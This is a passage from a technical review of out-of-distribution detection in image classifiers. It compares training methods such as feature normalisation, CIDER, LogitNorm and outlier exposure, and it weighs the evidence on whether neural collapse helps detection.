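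The normalised ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 needed only 60 epochs of training, compared with 350 for the standard one, but its classification accuracy was slightly lower (92.6% compared with 93.7%). Training it for 350 epochs changed its OOD detection scores little (96.0% on SVHN and 89.7% on CIFAR-100).

TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, is the exception in the table. Normalisation still improved detection of house numbers, but it slightly worsened detection of CIFAR-100 images and cut classification accuracy from 46.5% to 39.9%. The pattern was the same with a ResNet-50. The authors do not claim that the method works for every model or dataset, and they ran no ImageNet experiments.

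The baseline in these comparisons is also weak, because the feature norm of a standard network is a poor score. Softmax confidence on Liu and Qin's standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 reached 91.5% on SVHN and 87.2% on CIFAR-100. This comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that most of the real gain is on the far-OOD set, SVHN. The gain also doesn't depend on using the norm as the score. On the same normalised ResNet-18, averaged over 15 training runs, the max logit did about as well as the norm, with 96.9% on SVHN and 88.8% on CIFAR-100.

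### T2FNorm

Regmi and colleagues developed nearly the same method, T2FNorm, at about the same time. It also normalises features during training but multiplies them by a fixed factor of 10 before the final layer. It normalises them again when predicting a class. To detect OOD inputs, it skips the normalisation but keeps the factor of 10, so any score computed from the logits can use feature length.

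For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 of softmax confidence fell from 53.4% with standard training to 19.7%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 78.9% to 68.2%. Classification accuracy hardly changed. Regmi and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on these two small datasets and say that the results may not generalise to higher-resolution images.

Regmi and colleagues' measurements of feature length on CIFAR-10 do not fit the growth argument. Features trained with T2FNorm had an average norm of 0.90 for ID inputs and 0.15 for OOD inputs, much shorter than the 6.16 and 5.43 from standard training. Haas and colleagues found much longer features after normalised training. Regmi and colleagues used weight decay, which may explain the difference. Both groups still got a wide gap between ID and OOD inputs, so the growth does not seem to be essential. Under T2FNorm, ID features were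 six times as long as OOD features, compared with 1.13 times under standard training.

The earlier three-class example shows how this ratio affects softmax confidence. Suppose every feature points exactly along a class weight of length 1, so that only length can distinguish ID from OOD inputs. With the standard lengths of 6.16 for ID and 5.43 for OOD, the confidences are 99.98% and 99.94%. With the T2FNorm lengths, which are 9.0 and 1.5 after multiplying by 10, the ID confidence is almost exactly 100% and the OOD confidence is 83%.

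Regmi and colleagues confirmed that the length was responsible by normalising the features at scoring time too. This raised the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 19.7% to 48.7%, almost as high as with standard training.

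## Training a network to form compact class clusters on a sphere

A post-hoc detector uses the features that ordinary training produces. Cross-entropy training rarely brings the class means all the way to a simplex, and a network can lower this loss by lengthening its features as well as by turning them towards the right class. Some methods therefore change the training to arrange features in a way that suits detection. Haas and colleagues normalised features during training so that the length before normalisation could serve as a score. Methods that shape class clusters mostly discard the length and detect OOD inputs by direction.

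They work with unit-length embeddings, also called hyperspherical embeddings. The network computes a vector v and divides it by its length:

u = v / ‖v‖

All embeddings then lie on a sphere of radius 1, so training can lower the loss only by changing their directions. The dot product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. In most of this work, a small extra network called the projection head produces v by mapping the feature h to a shorter vector, typically with 128 entries.

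### Supervised contrastive training

Supervised contrastive training compares images with one another instead of with class weights. Each batch contains two randomly altered copies of every image. For image i the loss is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σ_{p in P(i)} log( e^(u_i·u_p/τ) / Σ_{a≠i} e^(u_i·u_a/τ) )

where P(i) is the set of other images in the batch from the same class, a runs over all the other images, and τ is a small constant called the temperature, often 0.1. The loss falls when images of one class point the same way and images of other classes point elsewhere.

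The detectors SSD+ (2021) and KNN+ (2022) use this loss and differ only in the score. SSD+ uses the Mahalanobis distance, and KNN+ uses the distance to the k-th nearest training embedding.

### CIDER

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that this loss leaves the classes too close together for detection. On CIFAR-10, the average angle between two class directions was 67 degrees with cross-entropy and 76 with the contrastive loss, compared with 96 in a ten-class simplex. Their method, CIDER, adds a term that pushes the classes apart.

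Each class c has a prototype p_c, a running average of its embeddings. Whenever an embedding u of that class arrives, the prototype becomes αp_c + (1 − α)u, rescaled to length 1. The loss has two terms:

L_comp = −(1/N) Σ_i log( e^(u_i·p_c(i)/τ) / Σ_j e^(u_i·p_j/τ) )

L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log( (1/(C−1)) Σ_{j≠i} e^(p_i·p_j/τ) )

In the first loss, i indexes the N training images and c(i) is the class of image i. In the second, i and j index classes. The total loss is L_dis + 2 L_comp, with τ = 0.1.

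The compactness term L_comp is cross-entropy with prototypes in place of classifier weights. It comes from modeling each class as a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a round Gaussian, with density proportional to e^(κ p_c·u). If all classes have the same concentration κ, the probability of class c given u is the softmax in the formula, with τ = 1/κ.

The dispersion term L_dis contains only prototypes, so it can affect the encoder only through the share 1 − α that each new embedding contributes to its prototype. That share was 5% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100.

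A simplex minimises the dispersion term, and the proof takes two steps. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so for each class i

log( (1/(C−1)) Σ_{j≠i} e^(p_i·p_j/τ) ) ≥ (1/(C−1)) Σ_{j≠i} p_i·p_j/τ

Averaging over all classes gives L_dis ≥ a/τ, where a is the average cosine between two prototypes. That average cannot fall below −1/(C−1), by the calculation that fixed the cosine in NC2, so

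L_dis ≥ −1/((C−1)τ)

Equality in the first step requires each prototype to have the same cosine with all the others, and equality in the second requires the prototypes to sum to zero. Prototypes that meet both conditions form the simplex. The simplex needs C−1 dimensions, so it fits in a 128-dimensional head for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The largest ID set that Ming and colleagues tried was a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

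The compactness term also decreases as the prototypes spread apart, but only very slightly once they are roughly perpendicular. With ten classes and every embedding exactly on its prototype, moving the prototypes from right angles to a simplex lowers the compactness term from 0.0004 to 0.0001 and the dispersion term from 0 to −1.1. This probably explains why a separate dispersion term makes a difference.

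CIDER widened the average angle between classes on CIFAR-10 to 88 degrees. The average angle between a test embedding and its own class prototype was 21 degrees, almost the same as the 22 degrees for the contrastive loss. With CIDER, OOD embeddings were on average 43 degrees further from their nearest prototype than ID embeddings were, compared with 30 degrees for the contrastive loss and 12 for cross-entropy.

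After training, CIDER scores an input by the cosine with its k-th nearest training embedding (k = 300 for CIFAR-100). These are the averages over five OOD sets, in percent, for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100:

| Training and score | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, softmax confidence | 83.1 | 75.3 |
| Cross-entropy, energy | 70.7 | 82.6 |
| SSD+ | 67.2 | 85.9 |
| KNN+ | 60.2 | 86.1 |
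| CIDER | 46.9 | 87.7 |

CIDER lowers FPR95 by 13 points relative to KNN+ but raises AUROC by only 1.5. Using the Mahalanobis score lowers CIDER's FPR95 slightly further, to 44.4%. On CIFAR-10, CIDER's FPR95 is only slightly lower than that of KNN+ (13.0% against 13.7%).

Ming and colleagues also trained with each term alone. The table gives AUROC on each OOD set and the classification accuracy. LSUN and iSUN are sets of scene photographs.

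| Loss | SVHN | LSUN | Textures | iSUN | Places365 | Average | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compactness only | 91.3 | 85.8 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 75.2 |
| Dispersion only | 46.5 | 69.8 | 44.3 | 55.0 | 54.8 | 54.1 | 2.0 |
| Both | 95.2 | 96.3 | 90.4 | 83.0 | 73.4 | 87.7 | 75.4 |

The dispersion term alone doesn't teach the network which cluster each image belongs to. Adding it to the compactness term raises the average AUROC by two points, and Ming and colleagues conclude that dispersion is key to detection, but the whole gain comes from LSUN. Over the other four test sets the average fell by 0.2 points, and on Places365 the AUROC fell by 6. Results on individual test sets are also noisy, since the AUROC on Places365 had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across three training runs.

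The contrastive methods, including CIDER, also trained for longer, at 500 epochs with two copies of each image. The cross-entropy networks trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 200 on CIFAR-100, so the contrastive networks processed five to ten times as many images. CIDER doesn't produce a classifier, so Ming and colleagues fitted a linear layer to the trained features. On CIFAR-100, this classifier was 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the cross-entropy network.

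### LogitNorm

LogitNorm keeps the ordinary classifier and changes only the loss. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* because cross-entropy rewards longer logit vectors and longer features even after the prediction is right. In their CIFAR-10 network, the logit vectors for images of house numbers grew longer along with those for ID images.

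Their remedy is to divide the logit vector z by its length inside the loss:

L = −log( e^(z_y/(τ‖z‖)) / Σ_j e^(z_j/(τ‖z‖)) )

where y is the correct class. The scaled logit vector always has length 1/τ, so only its direction can lower the loss. The temperature has to be small. With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss can never fall below 0.80, even for a perfect prediction, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 on CIFAR-10.

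At test time the network uses the original logits, including their length. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average logit length was 1.48 for ID images and 0.49 for house numbers, a ratio of 3. With cross-entropy training the lengths were 12.80 and 10.91, a ratio of 1.2. Short logits alone do not help. A penalty on logit length reduced the averages to 1.90 and 1.74, but softmax confidence had a worse FPR95 than with plain cross-entropy (57.6% against 49.5%).

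LogitNorm lowered the same figure to 15.7%, and on CIFAR-100 from 79.8% to 58.5%. But softmax confidence is the weakest common baseline. The energy score already reached 26.8% on the cross-entropy network for CIFAR-10, so much of the apparent gain was available without retraining. Ming and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100 was less favourable to LogitNorm, with an FPR95 of 78.4%, compared with 70.7% for the energy score on a cross-entropy network.

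In Wei and colleagues' tests, accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of cross-entropy, but the logit vectors were so short that confidence no longer matched accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 67 percentage points, compared with 3 for cross-entropy. Dividing the logits by one constant, fitted on held-out in-distribution data, reduced the gap to 0.4 points.

### What "collapse" means in Extended LogitNorm

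*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of feature collapse in LogitNorm, both different from the failure in which OOD inputs are mapped to the same features as ID inputs.

- Dimensional collapse: the training features vary along only a few directions. The measure is the set of singular values of the feature covariance matrix, each of which gives the variance along one direction. With LogitNorm, several of them were close to zero.
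- Origin collapse: OOD features gather near the origin. This already happens with cross-entropy, and Ding and colleagues argue that LogitNorm encourages it.

The first kind overlaps with neural collapse. In a fully collapsed ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, only 9 of the 512 singular values would be nonzero, and residual-based detectors rely on this. The second kind makes the feature norm useful as a score. A stronger reason to look for a better loss is that LogitNorm networks work badly with some post-hoc scores, particularly ReAct.

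The corrected loss replaces LogitNorm's scaling factor τ‖z‖ with the average distance from the feature to the decision boundaries of its predicted class m:

s(h) = (1/(C−1)) × Σ_{k≠m} |z_m − z_k| / ‖w_m − w_k‖

L = −log( e^(z_y/s(h)) / Σ_j e^(z_j/s(h)) )

This distance is also the numerator of the fDBD score. The loss has no temperature τ to tune. Doubling all the classifier's weights and biases doubles the logits and leaves the distances unchanged, so changing the length of the weights can scale the logits as τ would.

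Ding and colleagues attribute the improvement to where each scaling factor is smallest. LogitNorm's factor is smallest at a single point, the origin. The new factor is zero wherever all the logits are equal, and in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 those features form a 503-dimensional space, so features need not shrink to one point. This assumes that training moves features to where the scaling factor is small, which is doubtful. If the biases are zero, making a feature t times as long multiplies the logits and either scaling factor by t, so neither loss changes. Weight decay may still shorten features.

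The measured improvement doesn't depend on this explanation. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, scored with softmax confidence, far-OOD AUROC was 85.2% with cross-entropy, 91.5% with LogitNorm and 93.2% with the extended loss. Near-OOD AUROC was 76.0%, 74.6% and 76.9%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the choice of score made almost no difference to far-OOD AUROC with the extended loss. Six post-hoc scores ranged from 96.6% to 96.9%, compared with 86.5% to 93.2% with cross-entropy.

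### Comparisons with plain cross-entropy

Ding and colleagues also compared these training methods on one architecture, a ResNet-18, with the same scoring function. They report one training schedule, 100 epochs for the CIFAR sets and 90 for ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), and no separate schedule for CIDER, so the methods' training lengths were probably much closer than in Ming and colleagues' tests. Each cell gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC, in percent.

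| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | Softmax confidence | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 |
| LogitNorm | Softmax confidence | 92.3 / 96.7 | 78.5 / 81.5 | 82.7 / 93.0 |
| Extended LogitNorm | Softmax confidence | 92.9 / 96.7 | 79.7 / 84.5 | 83.1 / 93.6 |
| Cross-entropy | Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 |
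| CIDER | Nearest neighbours | 90.7 / 94.7 | 73.1 / 80.5 | 80.6 / 90.7 |
| Extended LogitNorm | Nearest neighbours | 92.6 / 96.6 | 80.1 / 82.8 | 82.7 / 96.1 |

CIDER performs better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but worse on both larger problems, and it trails by 7 points on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. The contrast with the earlier results is partly due to the OOD sets, which don't include LSUN, where CIDER did best. The shorter training may explain the rest.

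The extended loss improves far-OOD detection on all three ID sets, but it helps near-OOD detection mostly on CIFAR-10. Near-OOD AUROC fell for all six post-hoc scores on CIFAR-100 and for four of the six on ImageNet-200. The largest drop was 4 points, for SCALE on ImageNet-200. These figures from Ding and colleagues contradict their statement, in the supplement to the 2026 conference version, that the loss consistently improves both near-OOD and far-OOD detection.

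The extended loss improved in accuracy relative to cross-entropy with longer training. It was 0.6 points less accurate than cross-entropy on both CIFAR sets after 100 epochs, and matched it on ImageNet-200 after 90. After 200 epochs it matched cross-entropy on the CIFAR sets and was 0.5 points more accurate on ImageNet-200. LogitNorm was less accurate than cross-entropy in every case, by up to 1.4 points.

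Comparing all pairs of class weights adds little computation. Ding and colleagues estimate 9 to 10% for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, but this is too high because their code compares the weights once per batch, while they divide by roughly the computation for a single image. Memory is a more practical concern, because the printed code stores the difference between every pair of weight vectors. For a thousand classes and 2,048-dimensional features, this takes about 8 gigabytes at standard precision.

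### Normalised features bring collapse on earlier

Unit-length features also shorten training. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, normalised the last-layer features of two ResNets and found that neural collapse set in earlier. This is probably because the network can no longer lower its loss by lengthening features, so it has to turn them towards their class weights from the start.

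They tested the networks on the benchmark of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which trains a classifier with constraints on how its features respond to changes in the input. That method flags an input as unfamiliar when it falls where training features are sparse, and separately uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities to measure ambiguity between known classes. Normalisation shortened training for the ResNet-50, as it had for the ResNet-18, and the ResNet-50 reached comparable or better detection in 100 epochs instead of the standard 350.

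Haas and colleagues trained each network from fifteen random starting points, and normalisation substantially improved the worst of the fifteen results. This matters in practice because someone who trains a single network can't know whether its starting point was a good one. Haas and colleagues do not claim that neural collapse is the only cause of the improvement. Where retraining is impractical, normalising the features of a finished network, as Müller and Hein do for the Mahalanobis score, is an alternative that takes less computation.

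### Placing OOD features as well

The training methods described so far use only labelled ID images, so they don't control where the encoder places OOD features. If OOD images are available during training, the loss can act on their features directly. The standard method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on auxiliary OOD images.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add two terms to outlier exposure. The separation loss, for an auxiliary OOD image with feature h, is

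L_sep = (1/C) × Σ_c |cos(h, w_c)|

The first term reaches zero when h is perpendicular to every weight vector. This is a stronger condition than NC5, which concerns only the average OOD feature. The second term, the clustering loss, is −cos(h, w_y) for an ID feature h of class y and pulls the feature towards w_y. The network is trained with ordinary cross-entropy until the ID features cluster, then fine-tuned with all the terms.

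The detection score adds the average of |cos(h, w_c)| over the C classes to softmax confidence. In a collapsed network, a perfect ID feature has cosine 1 with its own class and −1/(C−1) with each of the C−1 others, so the absolute values sum to 2 and their average is 2/C. This is only 0.2 for ten classes and 0.02 for a hundred, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that adding this average improves only slightly on softmax confidence.

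For the CIFAR sets they used 300,000 outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images. A WideResNet gave these average FPR95 values, in percent, over five OOD sets:

| Training loss, besides cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier exposure | 3.4 | 37.8 |
| Outlier exposure and clustering | 3.6 | 39.9 |
| Outlier exposure and separation | 2.7 | 33.3 |
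| All three | 2.5 | 29.5 |

The clustering loss hurts when used alone and helps only once the separation loss has moved the outliers elsewhere. Without outliers, the contrastive methods were well behind on CIFAR-100, with 45.2% for KNN+ and 52.1% for CIDER. This reverses Ming and colleagues' ranking.

The benefit is smaller on ImageNet. With auxiliary images from ImageNet-21K, a ResNet-50 had an average FPR95 of 56.7%, compared with 59.7% for outlier exposure, and lost no accuracy. ReAct, a post-hoc method that Sun, Guo and Li introduced in 2021, has an average FPR95 of 31.4% on an ImageNet ResNet-50 without using any outliers. Even if the test sets and starting networks differ somewhat, fine-tuning on outliers doesn't look worthwhile there. On a ViT-B/16, the gain over outlier exposure was 0.6 points. That network's thousand weight vectors span its 768-dimensional feature space, so no direction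 is perpendicular to all of them and the separation loss cannot reach zero.

*BootOOD* avoids the need for outlier data by making its own. It first trains with cross-entropy past the point of zero training error, so that the features approach neural collapse. It then mixes pairs of features from different classes:

h_mix = λh_i + (1 − λ)h_j, with λ between 0 and 1

If h_i and h_j sit at two centred class means of length R in a simplex, the squared length of the mixture is

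R² × (1 − 2λ(1−λ) × C/(C−1))

For ten classes and λ = 1/2, the mixture is 0.67 times as long as a class mean. In the five-point example, the midpoint between classes 1 and 2 is (2.5, 4.33, 0), which has length 5 and points in the same direction as input D, which cannot be detected from the residual.

*BootOOD* trains a small auxiliary network, discarded afterward, to assign the mixtures to a few target lengths below the usual ID length. A weaker penalty discourages the mixtures from lining up with the class weights. This is meant to give near-OOD inputs shorter features without requiring those features to be perpendicular to the known classes, which is hard to achieve for inputs such as an unseen bird species.

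With a ResNet-18, *BootOOD* reached a near-OOD AUROC of 92.4% on CIFAR-10, 83.1% on CIFAR-100 and 84.2% on ImageNet-200. The CIFAR-10 result is slightly below Extended LogitNorm's best, and the other two are the highest among the methods described here that train without real outliers. Accuracy changed by −0.1, +1.7 and +0.2 points relative to the standard networks. *BootOOD* continues training networks that have already completed standard training, so the extra epochs may account for some of the gain.

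*BootOOD* also uses a different score on each dataset: the feature norm on CIFAR-10, the entropy of the softmax probabilities on CIFAR-100 and softmax confidence on ImageNet-200. The paper describes choosing the score using only ID validation data, but AUROC cannot be computed without OOD inputs, so it is unclear how the choice was made. The training is meant to shape the feature norm, yet the norm's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 43.1%, worse than guessing. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's plot for the same dataset, where ID features are clearly longer than OOD ones.

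The printed algorithm has a related problem. It scales every mixture to length 1 before measuring its distance from the global mean. If that mean is near the origin, all mixtures are about equally far from it, and the loss cannot make them shorter. Still, removing the length-based training lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 by about 4%, so the training helps, though perhaps not by the mechanism the paper proposes.

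## Does tighter collapse make detection better?

Many of the methods above assume that tight class clusters make unfamiliar inputs easier to spot. Researchers disagree about whether this is true, and two papers draw opposite conclusions from the same experiments by Haas and colleagues on normalised features. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, cite the experiments as evidence that collapse improves detection. Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, cite them as evidence that collapse harms detection and that normalisation partly undoes the harm.

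### The argument for tight clusters

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. ID test inputs land near the mean of their class.
2. OOD inputs land somewhere else.
3. Shrinking the clusters therefore reduces the overlap between ID and OOD inputs.

ID test inputs land roughly near their class means, but the tightness of the training clusters is a poor guide to how near. Hui and colleagues found that the spread of test features never became negligible. Suppose scores are normally distributed with the same mean for training images and new ID images, but a standard deviation of 0.1 for training images and 0.3 for new ones. A threshold that 95% of the training images pass then rejects 29% of the new ID images. Tightening only the training clusters makes this mismatch worse, so the threshold has to be set on held-out images.

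The premise that OOD inputs land away from the ID clusters has less support. Training on ID images alone does not control where OOD features go. A weight update that pulls the dog images together also moves the features of other images, probably more if they resemble dogs. In the five-point example, the ID input A is 1.50 from the mean of class 1 and the OOD input E is 1.74 from it. If training moves both features halfway to the mean, the distances become 0.75 and 0.87. The cluster is twice as tight, but E is as hard to tell from A as before.

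So the conclusion follows only if the OOD features stay put while the ID clusters shrink. To see how much depends on this, suppose that ID scores are normal with standard deviation σ, that OOD scores are normal with standard deviation s, and that the ID mean is higher by a gap δ. The difference between a random ID score and a random OOD score is then normal too, with mean δ and variance σ² + s². AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

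AUROC = Φ( δ / √(σ² + s²) )

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. The threshold that 95% of ID inputs pass lies 1.645σ below the ID mean, which gives

FPR95 = Φ( (1.645σ − δ) / s )

| Case | σ | s | δ | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 76% | 74% |
| Only the ID scores tighten | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 84% | 20% |
| ID scores tighten, gap halves | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 37% |
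| Everything shrinks tenfold | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 76% | 74% |

Tightening the ID scores alone raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84. Tightening them further would gain almost nothing, because AUROC is only 0.841 even at σ = 0. The remaining errors come from the spread of the OOD scores, which ID training does not control. If the OOD features shrink along with the ID features, AUROC does not improve.

In the case with the halved gap, AUROC is worse than it was with loose clusters, but FPR95 is better, at half its earlier value. With s = 1 and σ = 0.1, AUROC is worse than with loose clusters whenever the gap is below 0.71, but FPR95 would be better even if the gap vanished. Two studies of the same network could therefore disagree about whether collapse improves detection just because one reports FPR95 and the other AUROC.

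### Evidence from a frozen projector

Harun and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and report FPR95 on eight other image sets, including NINCO, CIFAR-100 and collections of birds, flowers, aircraft and pets. They scored every input with the energy score, which is computed from the logits, so their results may not carry over to scores based on residuals or angles.

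They compared the layers of a single VGG17, an older convolutional network, and found that layers with lower NC1, and so tighter clusters, tended to have lower FPR95 on four OOD sets, with a correlation of 0.77. They rescaled the errors on each OOD set to run from 0 to 1, so the correlation does not show how much detection improved. Depth is also a confounder. Later layers are more collapsed, but they also separate the classes better, and the energy score depends on that separation whether or not the clusters are tight.

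Their second line of evidence is an intervention. They placed a two-layer projector between the encoder and the classifier, set its weights to a simplex, froze them during training, and scaled the projector's output to length 1. A separate loss term keeps the encoder's features spread out, since collapse makes features less useful for learning new tasks. Compared with a trainable projector, the frozen one lowered NC1 from 0.498 to 0.393 and FPR95 from 74.0% to 65.1%.

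The frozen simplex is not the simplex of class means, however. For a layer of width D, the basic weight matrix is

√(D/(D−1)) × (I − 11ᵀ/D)

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a vector of ones. Multiplying activations by this matrix subtracts their average from each of them and rescales the result. Its rows form a simplex with D corners, one for each unit in the layer and not one for each of the 100 classes. Freezing it does not place the class means anywhere in particular, so the link to collapse rests on the measured drop in NC1.

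That link is weak within the paper's own results. These are eight versions of the VGG17 projector, in order of tightness, with FPR95 averaged over the eight OOD sets:

| Projector | NC1 | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No spreading term on the encoder | 0.260 | 67.5% |
| Twice as wide | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| One layer instead of two | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Main version | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Stronger spreading term | 0.428 | 65.9% |
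| Squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy | 0.469 | 71.8% |
| Trainable weights | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| No scaling to length 1 | 0.579 | 68.9% |

Across these eight versions, the correlation between NC1 and FPR95 is about 0.01, or about 0.37 without the outlying one-layer projector. The three tightest projectors all detect worse than the main version. In a small vision transformer, the full method reduced FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2% even though the clusters became looser (NC1 rose from 2.47 to 2.75). Freezing the classifier's own weights as a simplex raised FPR95 by 4.4 points. The frozen projector seems to help in this setup, but probably not because of tightness alone.

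Two other features of the experiments make the headline gains hard to interpret. Without the method, FPR95 was 94.9% for the VGG17 and 97.4% for a ResNet-18. Scoring inputs at random gives 95%, so these baselines detected OOD inputs about as well as chance, which is unusual for the energy score. The paper also treats the ID and OOD classes as disjoint, but they overlap. Boxers and Chihuahuas appear in both ImageNet-100 and the pet collection, and STL-10, another OOD set, has a dog class. The evaluation counts it as an error when a detector correctly accepts these images.

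### Evidence from center loss

A more direct way to tighten clusters is center loss, which adds to cross-entropy a penalty proportional to the squared distance between each feature and the center of its class. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it. Center loss made the clusters much more compact, raising the ratio of between-class to within-class spread from 2.5 to 7.5, but detection got slightly worse.

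The detector combines three numbers: the Mahalanobis distance of the normalised feature, its largest cosine with a class mean, and the entropy of the softmax probabilities. A small network called the calibration head turns these into one score. These are the AUROC values for the full detector:

| OOD set | With center loss | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 91.63% | 93.72% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes unlike those of CIFAR-10 | 89.55% | 90.79% |
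| Gaussian noise | 99.80% | 100.00% |
| Average | 93.66% | 94.83% |

The average differs by only 1.2 points, and each figure comes from a single training run. Ray repeated the version with center loss from five random starting points and got averages between 92.1% and 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The single run without center loss scored higher than all five, but it was never repeated, so chance could explain part of the gap.

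The calibration head is another limitation, because Ray trained it on 5,000 SVHN images and on Gaussian noise. The SVHN test images are different but come from the same source, so only CIFAR-100 tests the detector on a kind of input the head had never seen. The gap there is also 1.2 points, about three times the standard deviation across the five repeated runs, which makes it somewhat more convincing than the average gap. Training on SVHN may not have mattered much, since AUROC on SVHN rose slightly, from 91.6% to 92.2%, when Ray left those images out. The paper's text reports a fall to 89.1%, but this is the CIFAR-100 figure from the same row of results.

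Ray suggests two causes but tests neither. Center loss pulls each class inward without pushing the classes apart, so it may shrink the region between clusters where OOD features could stand out. It may also leave the shared covariance with almost no variance in some directions, which makes the Mahalanobis distance unstable. The normal-score calculation points to a third possible cause. When ID scores are already narrow compared with OOD scores, tightening them further barely raises AUROC, and even a small drop in the gap between them is enough to lower it.

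### Training on a single visual domain

Training can also discard the cues that show an input is out-of-distribution. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers trained on one visual domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue. The look that all the training images share doesn't help such a classifier tell its classes apart, so training does little to preserve it, even though it distinguishes a tissue slide from a house number.

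They turn this into a theorem. Suppose that an image x consists of domain cues x_d and class cues x_y that are statistically independent, and that training finds a representation z that keeps everything relevant to the class y and minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here I(a; b) is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and the constant β sets the balance between the two terms. By the theorem, I(x_d; z) = 0, so the representation contains no information about the domain. This is because, for independent cues, I(x; z) is at least I(x_d; z) + I(x_y; z), so keeping any domain information raises the first term. It cannot improve the second, because the domain is the same for every training image and reveals nothing about the class.

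Ordinary cross-entropy training does not minimise this quantity exactly, and Yang and colleagues accept that real networks may not compress fully. They extend the result with Fano's inequality, which shows that good detection requires the features to contain a minimum amount of domain information. Poor detection does not show that this information is missing, because the score may fail to use it. They acknowledge this and say that they do not measure the lost information directly.

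They fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on each of 11 single-domain datasets, leaving out about a third of the classes. The omitted classes served as in-domain OOD inputs, and eight unrelated image sets served as out-of-domain ones. The FPR95 values below are for the colon dataset and use the OpenOOD convention, which treats OOD images as the positive class.

| Score | Omitted tissue classes | Unrelated images |
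| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Energy | 61.0% | 70.7% |
| ReAct | 39.0% | 61.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features | 67.4% | 0.0% |
| ReAct after a DINOv2 filter | 40.6% | 0.7% |

The 53% that the abstract reports for handwritten digits is the average over all the unrelated sets. On the digits alone, softmax confidence got 38.2%. Both results are poor, since no person would mistake these images for tissue. The filter in the last row measures the distance from an image to its 50th nearest training image in the features of DINOv2, which is not fine-tuned. It rejects images whose distance is greater than that of 99% of the training images, and passes the rest to ReAct.

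The Mahalanobis result counts against the strict version of the theorem. This score uses the same fine-tuned ResNet-50 as the energy score and ReAct and detects most of the unrelated images, so the features still contain some of their domain cues. The logit scores miss these cues because they ignore feature components perpendicular to the class weights. Better scoring recovers much of the signal, but the near-perfect DINOv2 results show that it does not recover all of it.

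In their 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues measured the compression by the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares along the principal directions. If the variance is split evenly over k directions, the effective rank is k. In six of their eight datasets, the effective rank of a 2,048-dimensional ResNet-50 feature was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, so the features varied in hardly more directions than the classes require. When they fine-tuned DINOv2 itself on a single domain, the effective rank fell during training and FPR95 tended to rise.

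Retraining the ResNet-50 to reproduce DINOv2's class-independent features reversed some of this. The Mahalanobis score's FPR95 fell from 25.6% to 13.9% on unrelated images and from 70.1% to 59.1% on omitted classes. Looser features are probably not the only reason, since the retraining also adds information from a model trained on far more kinds of images. DINOv2 features alone are not enough, because their FPR95 was 1.1% on unrelated images but 81.2% on omitted classes.

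Loose clusters do not guarantee good detection either. Of the eight datasets, the rock photographs were the least compressed, with an effective rank about 62 times the number of classes. In the 2025 experiments, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 on unrelated images of 44.2% for the rock dataset, compared with 12.5% for colon tissue and 3.8% for kidney tissue, both severely compressed. The rock dataset has only about 1,550 training images, and some are odd, such as a marble countertop. A wide ID cluster leaves more room for OOD inputs, as in the argument for tight clusters.

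### Feature collapse and distance-preserving networks

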